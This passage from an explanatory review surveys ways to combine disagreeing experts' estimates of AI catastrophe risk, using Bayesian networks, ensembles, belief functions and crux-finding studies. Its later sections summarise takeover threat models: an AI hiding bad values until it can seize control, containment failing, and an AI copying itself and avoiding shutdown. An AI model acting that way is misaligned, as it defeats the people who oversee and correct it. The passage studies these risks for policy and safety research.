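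With equal weights this gives 32.5%, the same as the linear pool of the final answers. But the network can also revise the weights automatically. A gave the first premise eight times the probability that B did, so if that premise proves true, the odds in favour of A rise from 1:1 to 8:1.

| | Before any evidence | First premise true | First premise false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that A is right | 50% | 89% | 18% |
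| Probability of the second premise | 45% | 72% | 23% |
| Probability of catastrophe | 32.5% | 72% | 0% |

The linear pool also gives 72%, but representing it in a network usually requires links between nearly all the variables. Adding the worldview variable, W, introduces one node and leaves the existing arrows unchanged, so the premises stay independent once W is known, as both experts believe.

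An answer of 0% or 100% can eliminate an expert's worldview from the model. If Soares meant his 100% for premise 2 literally, and strong incentives to build APS systems then failed to appear, the probability of his worldview would drop to zero, and no later evidence could raise it. Organisers should therefore ask experts who round up to 100% whether they mean 99% or 99.99%.

The variable's probabilities also don't change when an event occurs that all the experts considered equally likely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and specialists continued to disagree about the risk from AI even though they agreed on many quantitative predictions about AI's future. The outcomes of those shared predictions can't shift weight from one group to the other.

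A single worldview variable treats A as right about everything or nothing. If the first premise is technical and the second political, A may be the better judge of only one, and the modeller can use a separate worldview variable for each. If the two variables are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 20%, the same as from averaging premise by premise. If there is an 80% chance that the same expert is right on both subjects, it is 27.6%. The model now has an explicit number, which critics can dispute, for how far someone's reliability on one subject carries over to another.

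The values of W can be schools of thought instead of individual people. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2026) divide expert opinion into three schools in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*. One school expects AI to automate many tasks without fundamentally reshaping or ending civilisation. They also find that the boundaries between the schools are sometimes porous and that many experts hedge between them.

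An expert who hedges should therefore be split between values of W. *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern, 2020) uses this method for causal models. If an expert has a 50% chance of being right, and is 70% confident in one model and 30% in another, the paper replaces that expert with two, one for each model, who have a 35% and a 15% chance of being right.

### Different parents and opposite arrows

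Experts with different worldviews may disagree about a node's parents as well as its probabilities. Suppose A thinks that public alarm determines whether governments regulate AI effectively, and B thinks industry lobbying does. The regulation node can have alarm, lobbying and W as parents. In its probability table, the probabilities can then vary only with alarm in the rows for A's worldview, and only with lobbying in the rows for B's.

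| Worldview | Public alarm | Lobbying | Probability of effective regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | strong or weak | 70% |
| A | no | strong or weak | 20% |
| B | yes or no | strong | 10% |
| B | yes or no | weak | 50% |

With the worldviews weighted equally, the probability is 40% when the public is alarmed and lobbying is strong. Weakening the lobby raises it to 60%, but the whole gain comes from B's worldview. A modeller who averaged each row without recording W would get the same two figures, but couldn't tell a campaigner that weakening the lobby won't help if A is right.

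This approach fails when experts draw the arrow between the same two variables in opposite directions. Say A thinks that heavy investment causes fast AI progress, while B thinks that fast progress attracts the investment. Each expert's own graph has no loop, but together the two arrows form one, which a Bayesian network can't contain. The worldview variable W doesn't help, because the network has only one graph for all values of W.

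One possible solution is to reverse B's arrow using Bayes' rule. Suppose both experts think that high investment and fast progress each have a 50% chance, and that if either occurs, the other does too 80% of the time. Their joint distributions are then identical, and both would infer a 20% chance of fast progress if they learned that investment was low. But if a government forced investment down, A would expect the chance of fast progress to fall to 20%, while B would expect it to stay at 50%. With the arrow reversed, the model matches B's predictions as long as nobody intervenes, but it misrepresents what B expects the policy to do.

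If the experts really disagree about timing, the modeller can use separate nodes for each year, so that this year's investment affects next year's progress, which affects investment the year after. Otherwise the model needs separate copies of the variables for A and B, and W selects which copy determines the final outcome. With many such disputes, two separate networks are easier to maintain.

### Merging the experts' graphs

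Combining several experts' graphs requires a structure that can hold them all. *The Topological Fusion of Bayes Nets* (Matzkevich and Abramson, 2013) starts with every node and the arrows from one expert's graph, then adds the second expert's arrows one at a time. If an arrow points against the existing order of the nodes, the algorithm reverses it before adding it. Reversing an arrow from X to Y requires new arrows from X's other parents to Y and from Y's other parents to X, so that the graph can still represent every dependence it could before.

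The procedure always produces a graph with no loops, but the result isn't unique and may contain many more arrows than necessary. In *Some Complexity Considerations in the Combination of Belief Networks*, Matzkevich and Abramson (2013) prove that finding the smallest set of arrows to reverse is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for every large network. Because of this, and because reversing or adding fewer arrows doesn't guarantee that the merged graph keeps the most independencies, software has to use rules of thumb.

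Merging the graphs doesn't determine which numbers belong in the tables. In an example from the paper on fusion, two experts agree on the arrow from a first event to a second. One gives the first event a probability of 80%, and the second a probability of 75% if the first happens and 10% if it doesn't. The other gives 10%, 90% and 60% for the same three probabilities. Both then learn that the second event has happened. Updating each expert separately gives 97% and 14% for the first event, an average of 56%, but averaging the tables before updating gives 66%.

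A worldview variable, W, with equal starting weights gives 55%. This is close to the average of the updated opinions because the experts had given the second event almost the same probability, 62% and 63%, so its occurrence barely changes their weights. A merged graph is therefore most useful for holding the experts' separate models. It includes the arrows that every expert needs, and the value of W determines whose probabilities apply.

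Merging is harder if the arrows stand for causes, because reversing an arrow then changes what an expert said. Richard Bradley, Franz Dietrich and Christian List proved in 2014 that no method of combining causal models can meet all of a set of reasonable requirements, a result that Friedenberg and Halpern discuss in *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas* (2020). Taking a vote on each arrow shows one way that a simple method can fail:

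- The first expert thinks investment causes progress, which causes public enthusiasm.
- The second thinks progress causes enthusiasm, which causes investment.
- The third thinks enthusiasm causes investment, which causes progress.

Each arrow wins by two votes to one, and the three winning arrows form a loop that none of the experts believes in.

Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern get around the impossibility result by merging causal models only when they are compatible. They start with a strict definition of compatibility and gradually weaken it, so that experts whose models agree only in parts can still contribute to a merged model. The method also uses each expert's probability of being correct when combining their judgments. They want to choose the best intervention, so they need to preserve the direction of cause and effect.

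This works best when experts know about different things. A specialist in computer chips and a specialist in government can each supply one part of a model of AI regulation, and the modeller can join the parts where they meet. Friedenberg and Halpern study experts of this kind. They also point out that if all the experts could supply the data behind their models, the best approach would be to learn a new model from the combined data. But the causal disputes about AI takeover mostly involve people with access to the same evidence, none of which comes from an actual takeover.

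### An ensemble of separate models

An ensemble keeps each worldview in its own model. One model might be a chain of premises like Carlsmith's, another might use the four layers of Cappelen and colleagues, and a third might simulate how AI developers and governments react to each other. The models don't need to share any variables, as long as they define the final outcome and the time period the same way.

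Participants in the 2026 workshop on AI risk modelling increasingly agreed that the field should expect to need several models. Jackson and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that different questions call for different models. A regulator checking whether a system has crossed a risk threshold needs precision near that threshold, while one choosing safeguards needs to know what causes the harm. The second is that comparing several models shows how much a result depends on structural assumptions. If models built on different assumptions give similar answers, modellers should be more confident in them, and if the answers differ, modellers can look for the assumptions responsible.

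That argument holds only if the models differ enough. Teams that read the same papers and ask the same experts may agree for reasons that have little to do with whether they are right.

Bayesian model averaging is the standard way to combine an ensemble. It weights each model's answer by the probability that the model is correct, given the evidence so far:

P(catastrophe | evidence) = the sum over all models of P(model | evidence) × P(catastrophe | model, evidence)

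Each model's updated weight is proportional to its starting weight times the probability it assigned to the evidence. The calculation is the same as for a worldview variable, except that each value of the variable now stands for a complete model.

Weather forecasters can weight models by how well they predicted past weather. Suppose one model gives an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days, another gives 60%, and it rains on all ten. If the models started with equal weights, the first model's weight rises to 95%. Jackson and colleagues cite research in which Bayesian model averaging produced well-calibrated weather forecasts with narrower ranges than the raw ensemble did, and they suggest that AI risk modellers take a similar approach.

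But the weather forecasters knew every day whether it had rained. If one model puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.1%, ten years without a catastrophe lowers the weight on the more pessimistic model only from 50% to 48%. A model in which the danger begins once AI reaches a certain level of ability loses no weight at all before then. As Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can validate a risk model without checking it against outcomes, and these models are meant to help prevent those outcomes. The weights in an ensemble for AI catastrophe are therefore mostly judgments about which arguments are convincing.

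### When models agree on what to do

Models with very different totals can still agree on which policies would help most. Jackson and colleagues think that this kind of agreement may matter more for decisions than accurate totals. Here is how two models might assess three policies that cost the same:

| Policy | Risk in the pessimistic model | Risk in the optimistic model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 2% |
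| Outside testing of new AI systems | 28% | 1.4% |
| Limits on computing power | 34% | 1.7% |
| Public reports of incidents | 38% | 1.9% |

Outside testing ranks first in both models, so a government that can afford only one policy can choose it without knowing which model is right. Deciding how much to spend requires a better estimate of the total risk, because testing lowers the risk by 12 percentage points in one model and 0.6 in the other.

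Some agreement about how to rank policies comes from the arithmetic. In a model that multiplies a chain of probabilities, as Carlsmith's does, halving the probability of any premise halves the total. Reviewers who agree on the proportion by which each policy lowers a premise will therefore rank the policies in the same order, whether their totals are 65% or 0.4%. Agreement between models with different structures is stronger evidence for a ranking.

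The ranking of policies can also reverse between worldviews. Someone who mainly fears that a single company will seize power might want developers to release their AI systems for anyone to run, while someone who mainly fears engineered pandemics might think this is the worst option. If the policy lowers the risk from 20% to 15% in the first person's model and raises it from 10% to 15% in the second's, the equally weighted average is 15% with or without the policy. A reader who saw only the average would conclude that the policy makes no difference.

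### Weights, duplicates and missing views

Someone has to choose the starting weights in a worldview variable or an ensemble, and no formula makes that choice neutral. Equal weights favour whichever school has more entries on the list. Modellers can reduce the problem by publishing the result for each worldview and letting users set the weights, as the Analytica model does. They can also calculate the weight at which a decision would change. Suppose a policy is worth adopting whenever the risk of catastrophe is above 10%, and the risk is 64% under worldview A and 1% under worldview B. Anyone who gives A more than a one-in-seven chance of being right should then support the policy. Two officials who give A a 30% and an 80% chance should both support it, so they don't need to settle their disagreement.

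Duplicate views are easy to miss. Suppose the organisers add a third expert, a close colleague of A who gives the same answers for the same reasons. If each person has equal weight, the probability of catastrophe rises from 32.5% to 43%, although nobody has supplied a new argument. Similarly, if the organisers combined the 21 superforecasters with Open Philanthropy's twelve reviewers and weighted each person equally, the superforecasters would have 64% of the total weight.

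Dividing the weight first among schools and then among the members of each school solves the problem for exact copies. But a school's view would gain weight if the school were split into several similar ones. Most experts' views also overlap only partly. Kokotajlo and Soares both worry about long chains of premises and doubt that warnings will produce an adequate response, but their reviews are far from identical. Organisers have to judge how much of each person's opinion is independent, and the written reasons from an elicitation are better evidence for that than the numbers.

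An average also can't fall outside the range of the views it includes. Whatever weights the modeller chooses, averaging A and B gives a probability of catastrophe between 1% and 64%. If both are wrong, new evidence moves the weight towards the one whose predictions were less bad. After enough evidence, the model may be almost certain of a false worldview.

A partial remedy is to add a value to W for "none of these", with a weight of perhaps 10%. Nobody knows what risk an unlisted worldview implies, but its weight limits how much it can affect the overall probability. If A and B share the remaining weight equally, the overall probability is 29% if the unlisted view implies no risk and 39% if it implies certain catastrophe.

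The extra value can also show the maintainers that their list is too short. If an event occurs that had a 5% chance according to A, 2% according to B and 50% under "none of these", the weight on "none of these" rises from 10% to 61%. The modeller's 50% is arbitrary, so the 61% isn't a measurement, but a jump of this size is a good reason to look for an expert who had expected the event.

### The Digital Consciousness Model

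Researchers on AI consciousness face a similar problem, because they disagree about which theory of consciousness is correct. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), Shiller, Clatterbuck, Muñoz Morán and colleagues at the research organisation Rethink Priorities present a model with separate worldviews, which they call stances. As *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains, each stance produces its own probability that a system is conscious, based on indicators observed in that system. The model then averages these probabilities, weighting each by how plausible the stance is.

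A parameter called support measures how much more likely an indicator is to appear in a conscious system than in an unconscious one. Suppose that under one stance, the starting probability that a system is conscious is 10% and an indicator has a support of three. Finding the indicator triples the odds and raises the probability to 25%. Under another stance, the same indicator might be irrelevant, so the probability stays at 10%. If the two stances are equally plausible, the average is 17.5%. Both stances can use the same observations, just as AI risk models with different worldviews could use the same benchmark results and incident reports.

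*The Economist* used the model in August 2026, with updated data and a calibration process from a forthcoming version. The model's developers examine how much its results depend on the starting probability and discuss stances it may be missing.

Researchers can't show that weighting worldviews gives accurate answers about whether a language model is conscious, because nobody has an independent way to find out. They can at least try a model that weights worldviews on easy cases, such as a person who is awake or a pocket calculator, and look for a fault if the answer is absurd. Theories that agree on these cases can still disagree about a language model, so passing the test gives little evidence about which theory deserves more weight.

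## Separating ignorance from disagreement

A model that stores each expert's numbers separately shows how far the experts disagree, but not how much any of them knows. One expert may put a risk at 50% after weighing strong arguments on both sides, and another may say 50% because they have no evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a coin that has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses with one that may be biased and that nobody has tossed. A reasonable estimate for heads is 50% in both cases, but only the first estimate has much evidence behind it.

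Someone who prefers single probabilities can reply that the difference between the coins appears when new evidence arrives. If every possible bias was equally likely before any flips, another head raises the estimate for the tested coin from 50% to about 50.5%, while a first head raises the estimate for the untested coin to 67%. A Bayesian network can represent this difference with a node for the coin's bias. But an expert who gives only a final figure for AI catastrophe has not said how much new evidence would change it.

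### Belief and Plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes asking experts for more than a probability. His example is a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 2/3, because the three unseen sides could all be blank or all have stars. A single estimate of 1/3, based on the sides you have seen, would not show that range.

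Lohn describes this state of knowledge with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). For the die, the triplet [C, N, I] is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Three further quantities follow from it:

- Belief = C, the strength of the evidence for the event (1/6 for the star)
- Plausibility = C + I, or 1 − N, which is what remains after removing the evidence against it (4/6)
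- Probability = C ÷ (C + N), which leaves ignorance out (1/3)

Very different triplets can produce the same probability. In one study, forecasters concerned about AI put the risk of existential catastrophe at 25%, while sceptics put it at 0.1%. Lohn shows that the two groups could still have the same Belief.

| | C (Belief) | N | I | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with no ignorance | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
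| Expert with very little evidence | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.25 |
| Concerned group, possible triplet | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.9985 | 0.25 |
| Sceptics, possible triplet | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.5005 | 0.001 |

If the last two rows were right, the groups would agree about the case for catastrophe and disagree only about the case against it. Lohn doubts that they meant this. Nobody had asked either group for a triplet, but the concerned forecasters pointed to more intelligent species that had driven others to extinction, which suggests a high C, and the sceptics argued that sweeping changes tend to be slow, which suggests a high N.

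### Combining two experts

The mathematics comes from a theory of evidence that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, Shafer gives a partially reliable witness as one of the theory's main examples. In Lohn's version, Mrs Peacock, who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Her testimony justifies an 80% Belief in his guilt. The remaining 20% represents ignorance rather than evidence of his innocence, because an unreliable witness may still happen to be right.

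To combine two sources, an analyst multiplies each number in one triplet by each number in the other. Suppose one expert assigns 15% to catastrophe and 85% to safety, while another assigns 20% to catastrophe and 80% to safety.

| | Second expert: catastrophe (0.20) | Second expert: no catastrophe (0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| First expert: catastrophe (0.15) | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| First expert: no catastrophe (0.85) | 0.17 | 0.68 |

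The experts contradict each other in two of the four cells, and the values in those cells add up to a conflict of 0.29. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance and gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], so Belief is 3% and Plausibility is 32%. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the other values by 0.71, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. The resulting Belief of 4.2% is lower than either expert's figure because the rule treats each expert as a separate source of evidence for safety.

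If the remainders represent ignorance instead, the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.20, 0, 0.80]. The two views don't conflict, and both rules give a Belief of 32% and a Plausibility of 100%. The analyst therefore needs to know what the experts meant by the other 85% and 80%.

The two rules also give similar results when both experts admit a lot of ignorance. If an analyst trusts each of the original experts only 30% and moves the rest of their certainty into ignorance, Belief is 7.8% under Dempster's rule and 7.6% under Yager's. *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, a survey from Sandia National Laboratories, covers many other rules.

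The conflict is a poor measure of disagreement. Two experts who both gave [0.15, 0.85, 0] would have a conflict of 0.255, although they agree exactly. Yager's rule would then assign 25.5% to ignorance, even though neither expert claimed any. Telling ignorance from disagreement requires looking at each expert's separate triplet.

### Slight evidence and shared evidence

Lohn's formula for probability fails when an expert has only a little evidence, all of it on one side. For example, an expert with slight evidence for catastrophe and none against it might give [0.01, 0, 0.99], where the last number is ignorance. The formula then divides 0.01 by 0.01 and gives catastrophe a probability of 1. It does the same for the two experts whose remainders were all ignorance, and it gives no answer for an expert with no evidence at all.

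The formula assumes that what the expert doesn't know would divide between the two outcomes in the same proportion as what the expert knows. That is a strong assumption about AI, though it may be reasonable for the hidden sides of a die. Philippe Smets proposed another conversion, which splits the ignorance equally between the two outcomes. It turns [0.01, 0, 0.99] into 50.5%. It turns the triplets for the sceptics and the concerned group into 25% and 50%, so the gap between them shrinks from 250-fold to twofold. Under Smets's conversion, an expert who puts catastrophe at 0.1% can't claim more than 0.2% ignorance.

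Dempster's and Yager's rules also treat the experts as independent, but most people who give estimates of AI risk have read many of the same arguments. Suppose ten people read one report and each comes away 15% certain of catastrophe. Dempster's rule raises their combined Belief in catastrophe to 80% if each assigns the remaining 85% to ignorance, but lowers it to about one in 34 million if each assigns that 85% to safety. For experts who have assessed the same evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which keeps the result between their individual figures when the triplets are similar.

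### Pearl's criticism

In *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, Judea Pearl (1990), who did much to develop Bayesian networks, interprets Belief as the probability that the evidence is enough to prove a statement. He argues that people seldom ask for this probability. An engineer with a broken circuit usually wants to know how likely it is that a component is faulty, not how likely it is that the evidence proves it faulty.

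Sometimes the second kind of question is the right one. *Re: Bayesian Networks and Belief Functions* (Pearl, 1999), an email to other researchers, uses the example of a school timetable. One teacher has an 80% chance of being unavailable on Mondays and Thursdays. A colleague who hates working on Tuesday evenings may ask how likely it is that no possible timetable will avoid them. Belief answers that question, and Plausibility answers whether the colleague could get a particular class. A policymaker deciding how to prepare for AI catastrophe more often needs to know how likely it is.

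Using Belief to make decisions can produce odd results. Pearl imagines that Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and will pay Paul $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter guesses by tossing a coin. Paul has a 50% chance of winning, but his Belief that he will win is zero, since neither result of the toss guarantees it. If he learns which sandwich Mary made, his Belief rises to 50%, whether it is ham or turkey. Someone who acted on Belief could therefore pay for information that should make no difference.

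The gap between Belief and Plausibility can also disappear when important information is missing. In one example, one of three prisoners will be executed, and a jailer tells the first prisoner that the second will go free. Dempster's rule then gives both a Belief and a Plausibility of 50% that the first prisoner will die. But the true probability could be anywhere from 0% to 50%, depending on how the jailer chooses whom to name when both of the other prisoners will go free. Shafer replies that the same puzzle arises in ordinary probability unless the model includes the jailer's method of choosing.

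A more practical problem for formal models of AI risk is that belief functions can't properly represent some conditional probabilities. An expert may know how likely a serious incident is under strong and under weak monitoring, but have no idea which kind a company will use. Pearl proves that no belief function can represent this state of knowledge exactly. A Bayesian network can store both conditional probabilities in its tables, but calculating the overall risk still requires a probability that the company will use strong monitoring.

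Lohn quotes Pearl's praise for Belief and Plausibility as "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered", but Pearl goes on to argue that the available methods for combining evidence make no use of this richness. He suggests treating a triplet as a report about evidence and using it to update a starting probability, which someone must still supply. The update multiplies the odds of catastrophe by the Plausibility of catastrophe divided by the Plausibility of no catastrophe. For [0.01, 0, 0.99], the factor is 1 ÷ 0.99, which raises a starting probability of 5% to 5.05%, a sensibly small change for such slight evidence.

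Lohn accepts that the combination rules can give varied and sometimes paradoxical results, and that no rule is always best. Experts asked for Belief and Plausibility are still trying "to quantify the unknowable", and they have had less practice estimating these than probabilities. Lohn's main aim is clearer communication rather than greater accuracy. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, and also ask how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and, separately, against it. Those questions are useful even if nobody combines the answers with a formula.

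### Sets of probabilities

The main alternative is to represent uncertainty with a set of ordinary probability distributions. Philosophers sometimes compare the set to a committee whose members each have a definite opinion. When evidence arrives, each member updates separately, and the model reports the lowest and highest answers.

In the earlier sections, expert A gave each of two premises a probability of 80% and expert B gave each 10%, so the probability of catastrophe ranges from 1% to 64%. Because the set does not average the experts' views, the premises remain independent within each member, as they were for each expert. But the set has no weights to revise. If the first premise turns out to be true, the range becomes 10% to 80%, and B counts for as much as before despite having predicted badly. A worldview variable would shift weight to A.

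A credal network is a Bayesian network whose tables hold sets of probabilities, often ranges, instead of single numbers. The modeller has to decide whether the ranges in different tables can vary independently. The philosopher Wallace and the anonymous engineer who reviewed Carlsmith's report gave probabilities for the first five premises that multiply to 1.7% and 3.2%. If the modeller uses the range between their answers for each premise and lets all five vary independently, the result runs from 0.1% to 49%. If the modeller keeps each reviewer's numbers together, it runs from 1.7% to 3.2%.

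Ranges can also show that nobody knows how two premises are linked. If A gives each premise 80% but has no view about the link, the probability that both are true can be anything from 60% to 80%. For B, who gives each 10%, it can be anything from 0% to 10%. Dropping the assumption of independence widens the overall range from 1–64% to 0–80%.

A wide range can mean either that the experts lack evidence or that they disagree about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two equally reliable witnesses, one reporting that a coin favours heads and the other that it favours tails. The range is wide even though there is evidence on both sides. Adding an expert can widen a range but never narrow it, and the estimates of Open Philanthropy's twelve reviewers already run from practically zero to more than 77%.

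New evidence may not narrow a range of probabilities. A range of 0% to 100% stays that wide after any evidence short of proof, because it includes the views of people who were already certain. A range can even widen whatever the new evidence is. Suppose two experts both put a risk at 20% and think a government is equally likely to allow or forbid the release of powerful AI models for anyone to run. One thinks the risk will be 10% if the government allows it and 30% if it forbids it, and the other thinks the reverse. Either decision turns their shared estimate of 20% into a range of 10% to 30%. The experts agreed on the average risk but not on which policy was safer, and the decision reveals that disagreement.

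Smith (2022), in *Respecting evidence*, argues that belief functions do better than sets of probabilities at keeping people's beliefs in line with their evidence.

### Deciding with a wide range

As with an ensemble, a decision-maker can act despite a wide range of estimates if the same policy is best under every expert's estimates. The decision-maker has to compare the policies one expert at a time, because the ranges for two policies can overlap even when every expert thinks the same one is better.

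Strat (1990) points out in *Decision Analysis Using Belief Functions* that when experts favour different options, no theory can recommend one without a further assumption. This also applies to sets of probabilities. Suppose a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, and a policy would halve its probability but add a loss of 5. The expected losses are as follows.

| | According to A | According to B |
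|---|---|---|
| No policy | 64 | 1 |
| Policy | 37 | 5.5 |

A cautious government might choose the option whose worst figure is lowest, which here is the policy. This rule gives all the influence to the most pessimistic expert. Under it, the government would still adopt the policy at a cost of 31, even though B expects it to prevent a loss of only 0.5. Another rule is to choose the option with the smallest possible mistake, measured by how much worse it could be than the best alternative. At a cost of 5, adopting the policy could be a mistake of 4.5 and rejecting it a mistake of 27, so the government would again adopt it. At a cost of 31, the possible mistakes are 30.5 for adopting and 1 for rejecting, so the government would reject it.

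Decisions made one at a time can go wrong even when each looks reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two bets on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Someone with no idea of the bias might decline each bet, but accepting both guarantees a $5 profit. A funder who can't tell which of two worldviews is right could make the same mistake with two safety programmes that each help under only one worldview, by rejecting both without checking whether the pair would be worth funding whichever worldview is right.

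## Finding the questions on which experts divide

When two worldviews favour different policies, a government would like to learn which is right before choosing. To find out, it needs a crux, a question whose answer would substantially change what an expert believes about the final outcome. Researchers have looked for cruxes in published arguments and asked experts which future events would change their probabilities.

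### Bostrom and Goertzel on superintelligence

In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) built what they believe was the first risk model of a dispute between experts about superintelligence, meaning AI that is far more capable than people in a wide range of fields. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued in a 2014 book that such a system might take over the world to pursue goals people would reject, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel had published two replies.

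The model is a fault tree with catastrophe at the top. Catastrophe requires six things: superintelligence is possible, someone builds an AI that improves itself to that level, containment fails, people fail to give the AI safe goals, the AI doesn't develop safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it from acting. The probability of catastrophe is the product of their probabilities. Bostrom and Goertzel's dispute doesn't concern the first, second or last, so Baum and colleagues set those to 100% and estimated the other three for each expert.

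| | Bostrom's view | Goertzel's view | Bostrom | Goertzel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | An AI with bad values will hide them until it is strong enough to take over | It will give itself away before it learns to deceive people | 60% | 50% |
| People fail to give the AI safe goals | Human values are much harder to build in than simple goals | They are only somewhat harder to learn than other complex things | 90% | 40% |
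| The AI doesn't develop safe goals by itself | It will protect whatever goals it has | Superintelligent minds may converge on similar values | 95% | 50% |

The model gives a 51% probability of catastrophe with Bostrom's figures and 10% with Goertzel's. Replacing just one of Goertzel's figures with Bostrom's raises the 10% to 12% if the figure is for containment, 19% if it is for the AI's own development of goals, and 22.5% if it is for the goals that people give the AI. In this model, then, the main crux is how hard it is to give an AI human values.

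Baum and colleagues chose all these numbers themselves after reading the two experts, and say they have low confidence in them. They also gave more weight to the arguments they found more plausible, mostly Goertzel's on the first two points and Bostrom's on the third, and got 25%. Equal weights for each point give 26%.

Baum and colleagues concluded that Bostrom and Goertzel would both seem to regard superintelligence as a major risk. That agreement depends heavily on the three probabilities they set to 100%. If there were only a 10% chance that anyone would build a self-improving AI of this kind, the totals would be 5% and 1%. They acknowledge that their figures are probably too high for this reason, and think the detail of the analysis is worth more than the totals. The tree also counts an AI as safe once people have given it safe goals. On Goertzel's view, though, an AI that starts with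 good values could drift towards bad ones if superintelligent minds converge on similar values.

The model is more useful for explaining why the two experts disagree about confinement, or cutting an AI off from the outside world. Bostrom favours it, while Goertzel thinks an AI in contact with people is less likely to go wrong. Confinement makes a failure of containment less likely, but it may make it harder for the AI to learn human values. Bostrom's figures give a 90% chance that people will fail to give the AI safe goals. Confinement can't raise that chance much, so any measure that cuts containment failures by more than a tenth will reduce the total risk. Goertzel's figure is 40%, so the same chance could in principle rise to two and a half times its present level, which would outweigh even a halving of containment failures.

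### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics for their own estimates. The researchers found the concerned participants, all specialists, through the effective altruism movement and Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists.

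For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They were asked to find questions, mostly to be settled by 2030, whose answers would most change each group's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

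Opinions hardly moved. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk after GPT-4's release. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap.

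One of the best short-term questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics put little trust in theoretical arguments but would take a demonstration seriously, while the concerned group would worry less if years of progress passed without one. But Rosenberg and colleagues expect the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to roughly 21.5.

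Most of the other good questions mattered mainly to one side. The concerned group cared most about progress in alignment research, and the sceptics about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Some popular topics, such as AI's economic effects over the next few years, were poor cruxes for both. Both groups found it highly informative whether their own peers would change their minds. That is reasonable if peers would change their minds only after surprising news, but a modeller would still need to know what the news was.

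A question can be informative to both sides of a disagreement without bringing them closer together. Rosenberg and colleagues call a question convergent if they expect its answer to reduce the disagreement and divergent if they expect the answer to increase it. Suppose a concerned expert puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%, a sceptic puts it at 1%, and evaluators are looking for a dangerous ability.

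| | Concerned expert | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 20% | 1% | 19 points |
| Probability that evaluators find the ability | 60% | 10% | |
| Risk if they find it | 28% | 5.5% | 22.5 points |
| Risk if they don't | 8% | 0.5% | 7.5 points |

To calculate the expected gap, the modeller needs one probability for the finding. Rosenberg and colleagues use the geometric mean of the two experts' odds, which here gives 29%. The expected gap is then about 12 points, so the question is convergent, although a positive finding would push the two further apart. (Their own measure of disagreement is logarithmic, but the reasoning is the same.)

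The gap shrinks in expectation only because the experts disagree about how likely the finding is. If they agreed about that, the finding could still raise or lower their estimates, but the expected gap would stay at 19 points or grow. This is because each expert's two possible estimates average back to the present one, so the difference between the experts also averages back to its present value.

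### Conditional trees

Rosenberg and colleagues' participants had to think of good questions themselves. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a more structured way to generate them. A conditional tree is a small Bayesian network of forecasting questions that gives the probability of the final outcome for each answer to the earlier questions.

The team interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk, plus three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Interviewees first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then suggested events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by about 2030 and would greatly raise that probability. They picked the best one, made it more specific, and said how likely extinction would be if it happened. The interviewer then repeated the exercise for later dates.

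Question writers turned the answers into 75 questions that someone could settle without dispute. This sometimes took ingenuity. For example, one expert's warning sign was the arrival of what Carlsmith calls an APS system, so the writers asked whether Carlsmith would say by 2030 that he is at least 90% confident that one exists.

Eight sceptical superforecasters then judged all 75 questions quickly, and spent longer on a shortlist. Eleven concerned experts also answered parts of the shortlist. McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, which combines how far each answer would move a forecaster with how likely that answer is. For a question c and a final outcome U, it is

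VOI = P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c), P(U))

where D measures how far a new probability q is from an old one p:

D(q, p) = q × ln(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

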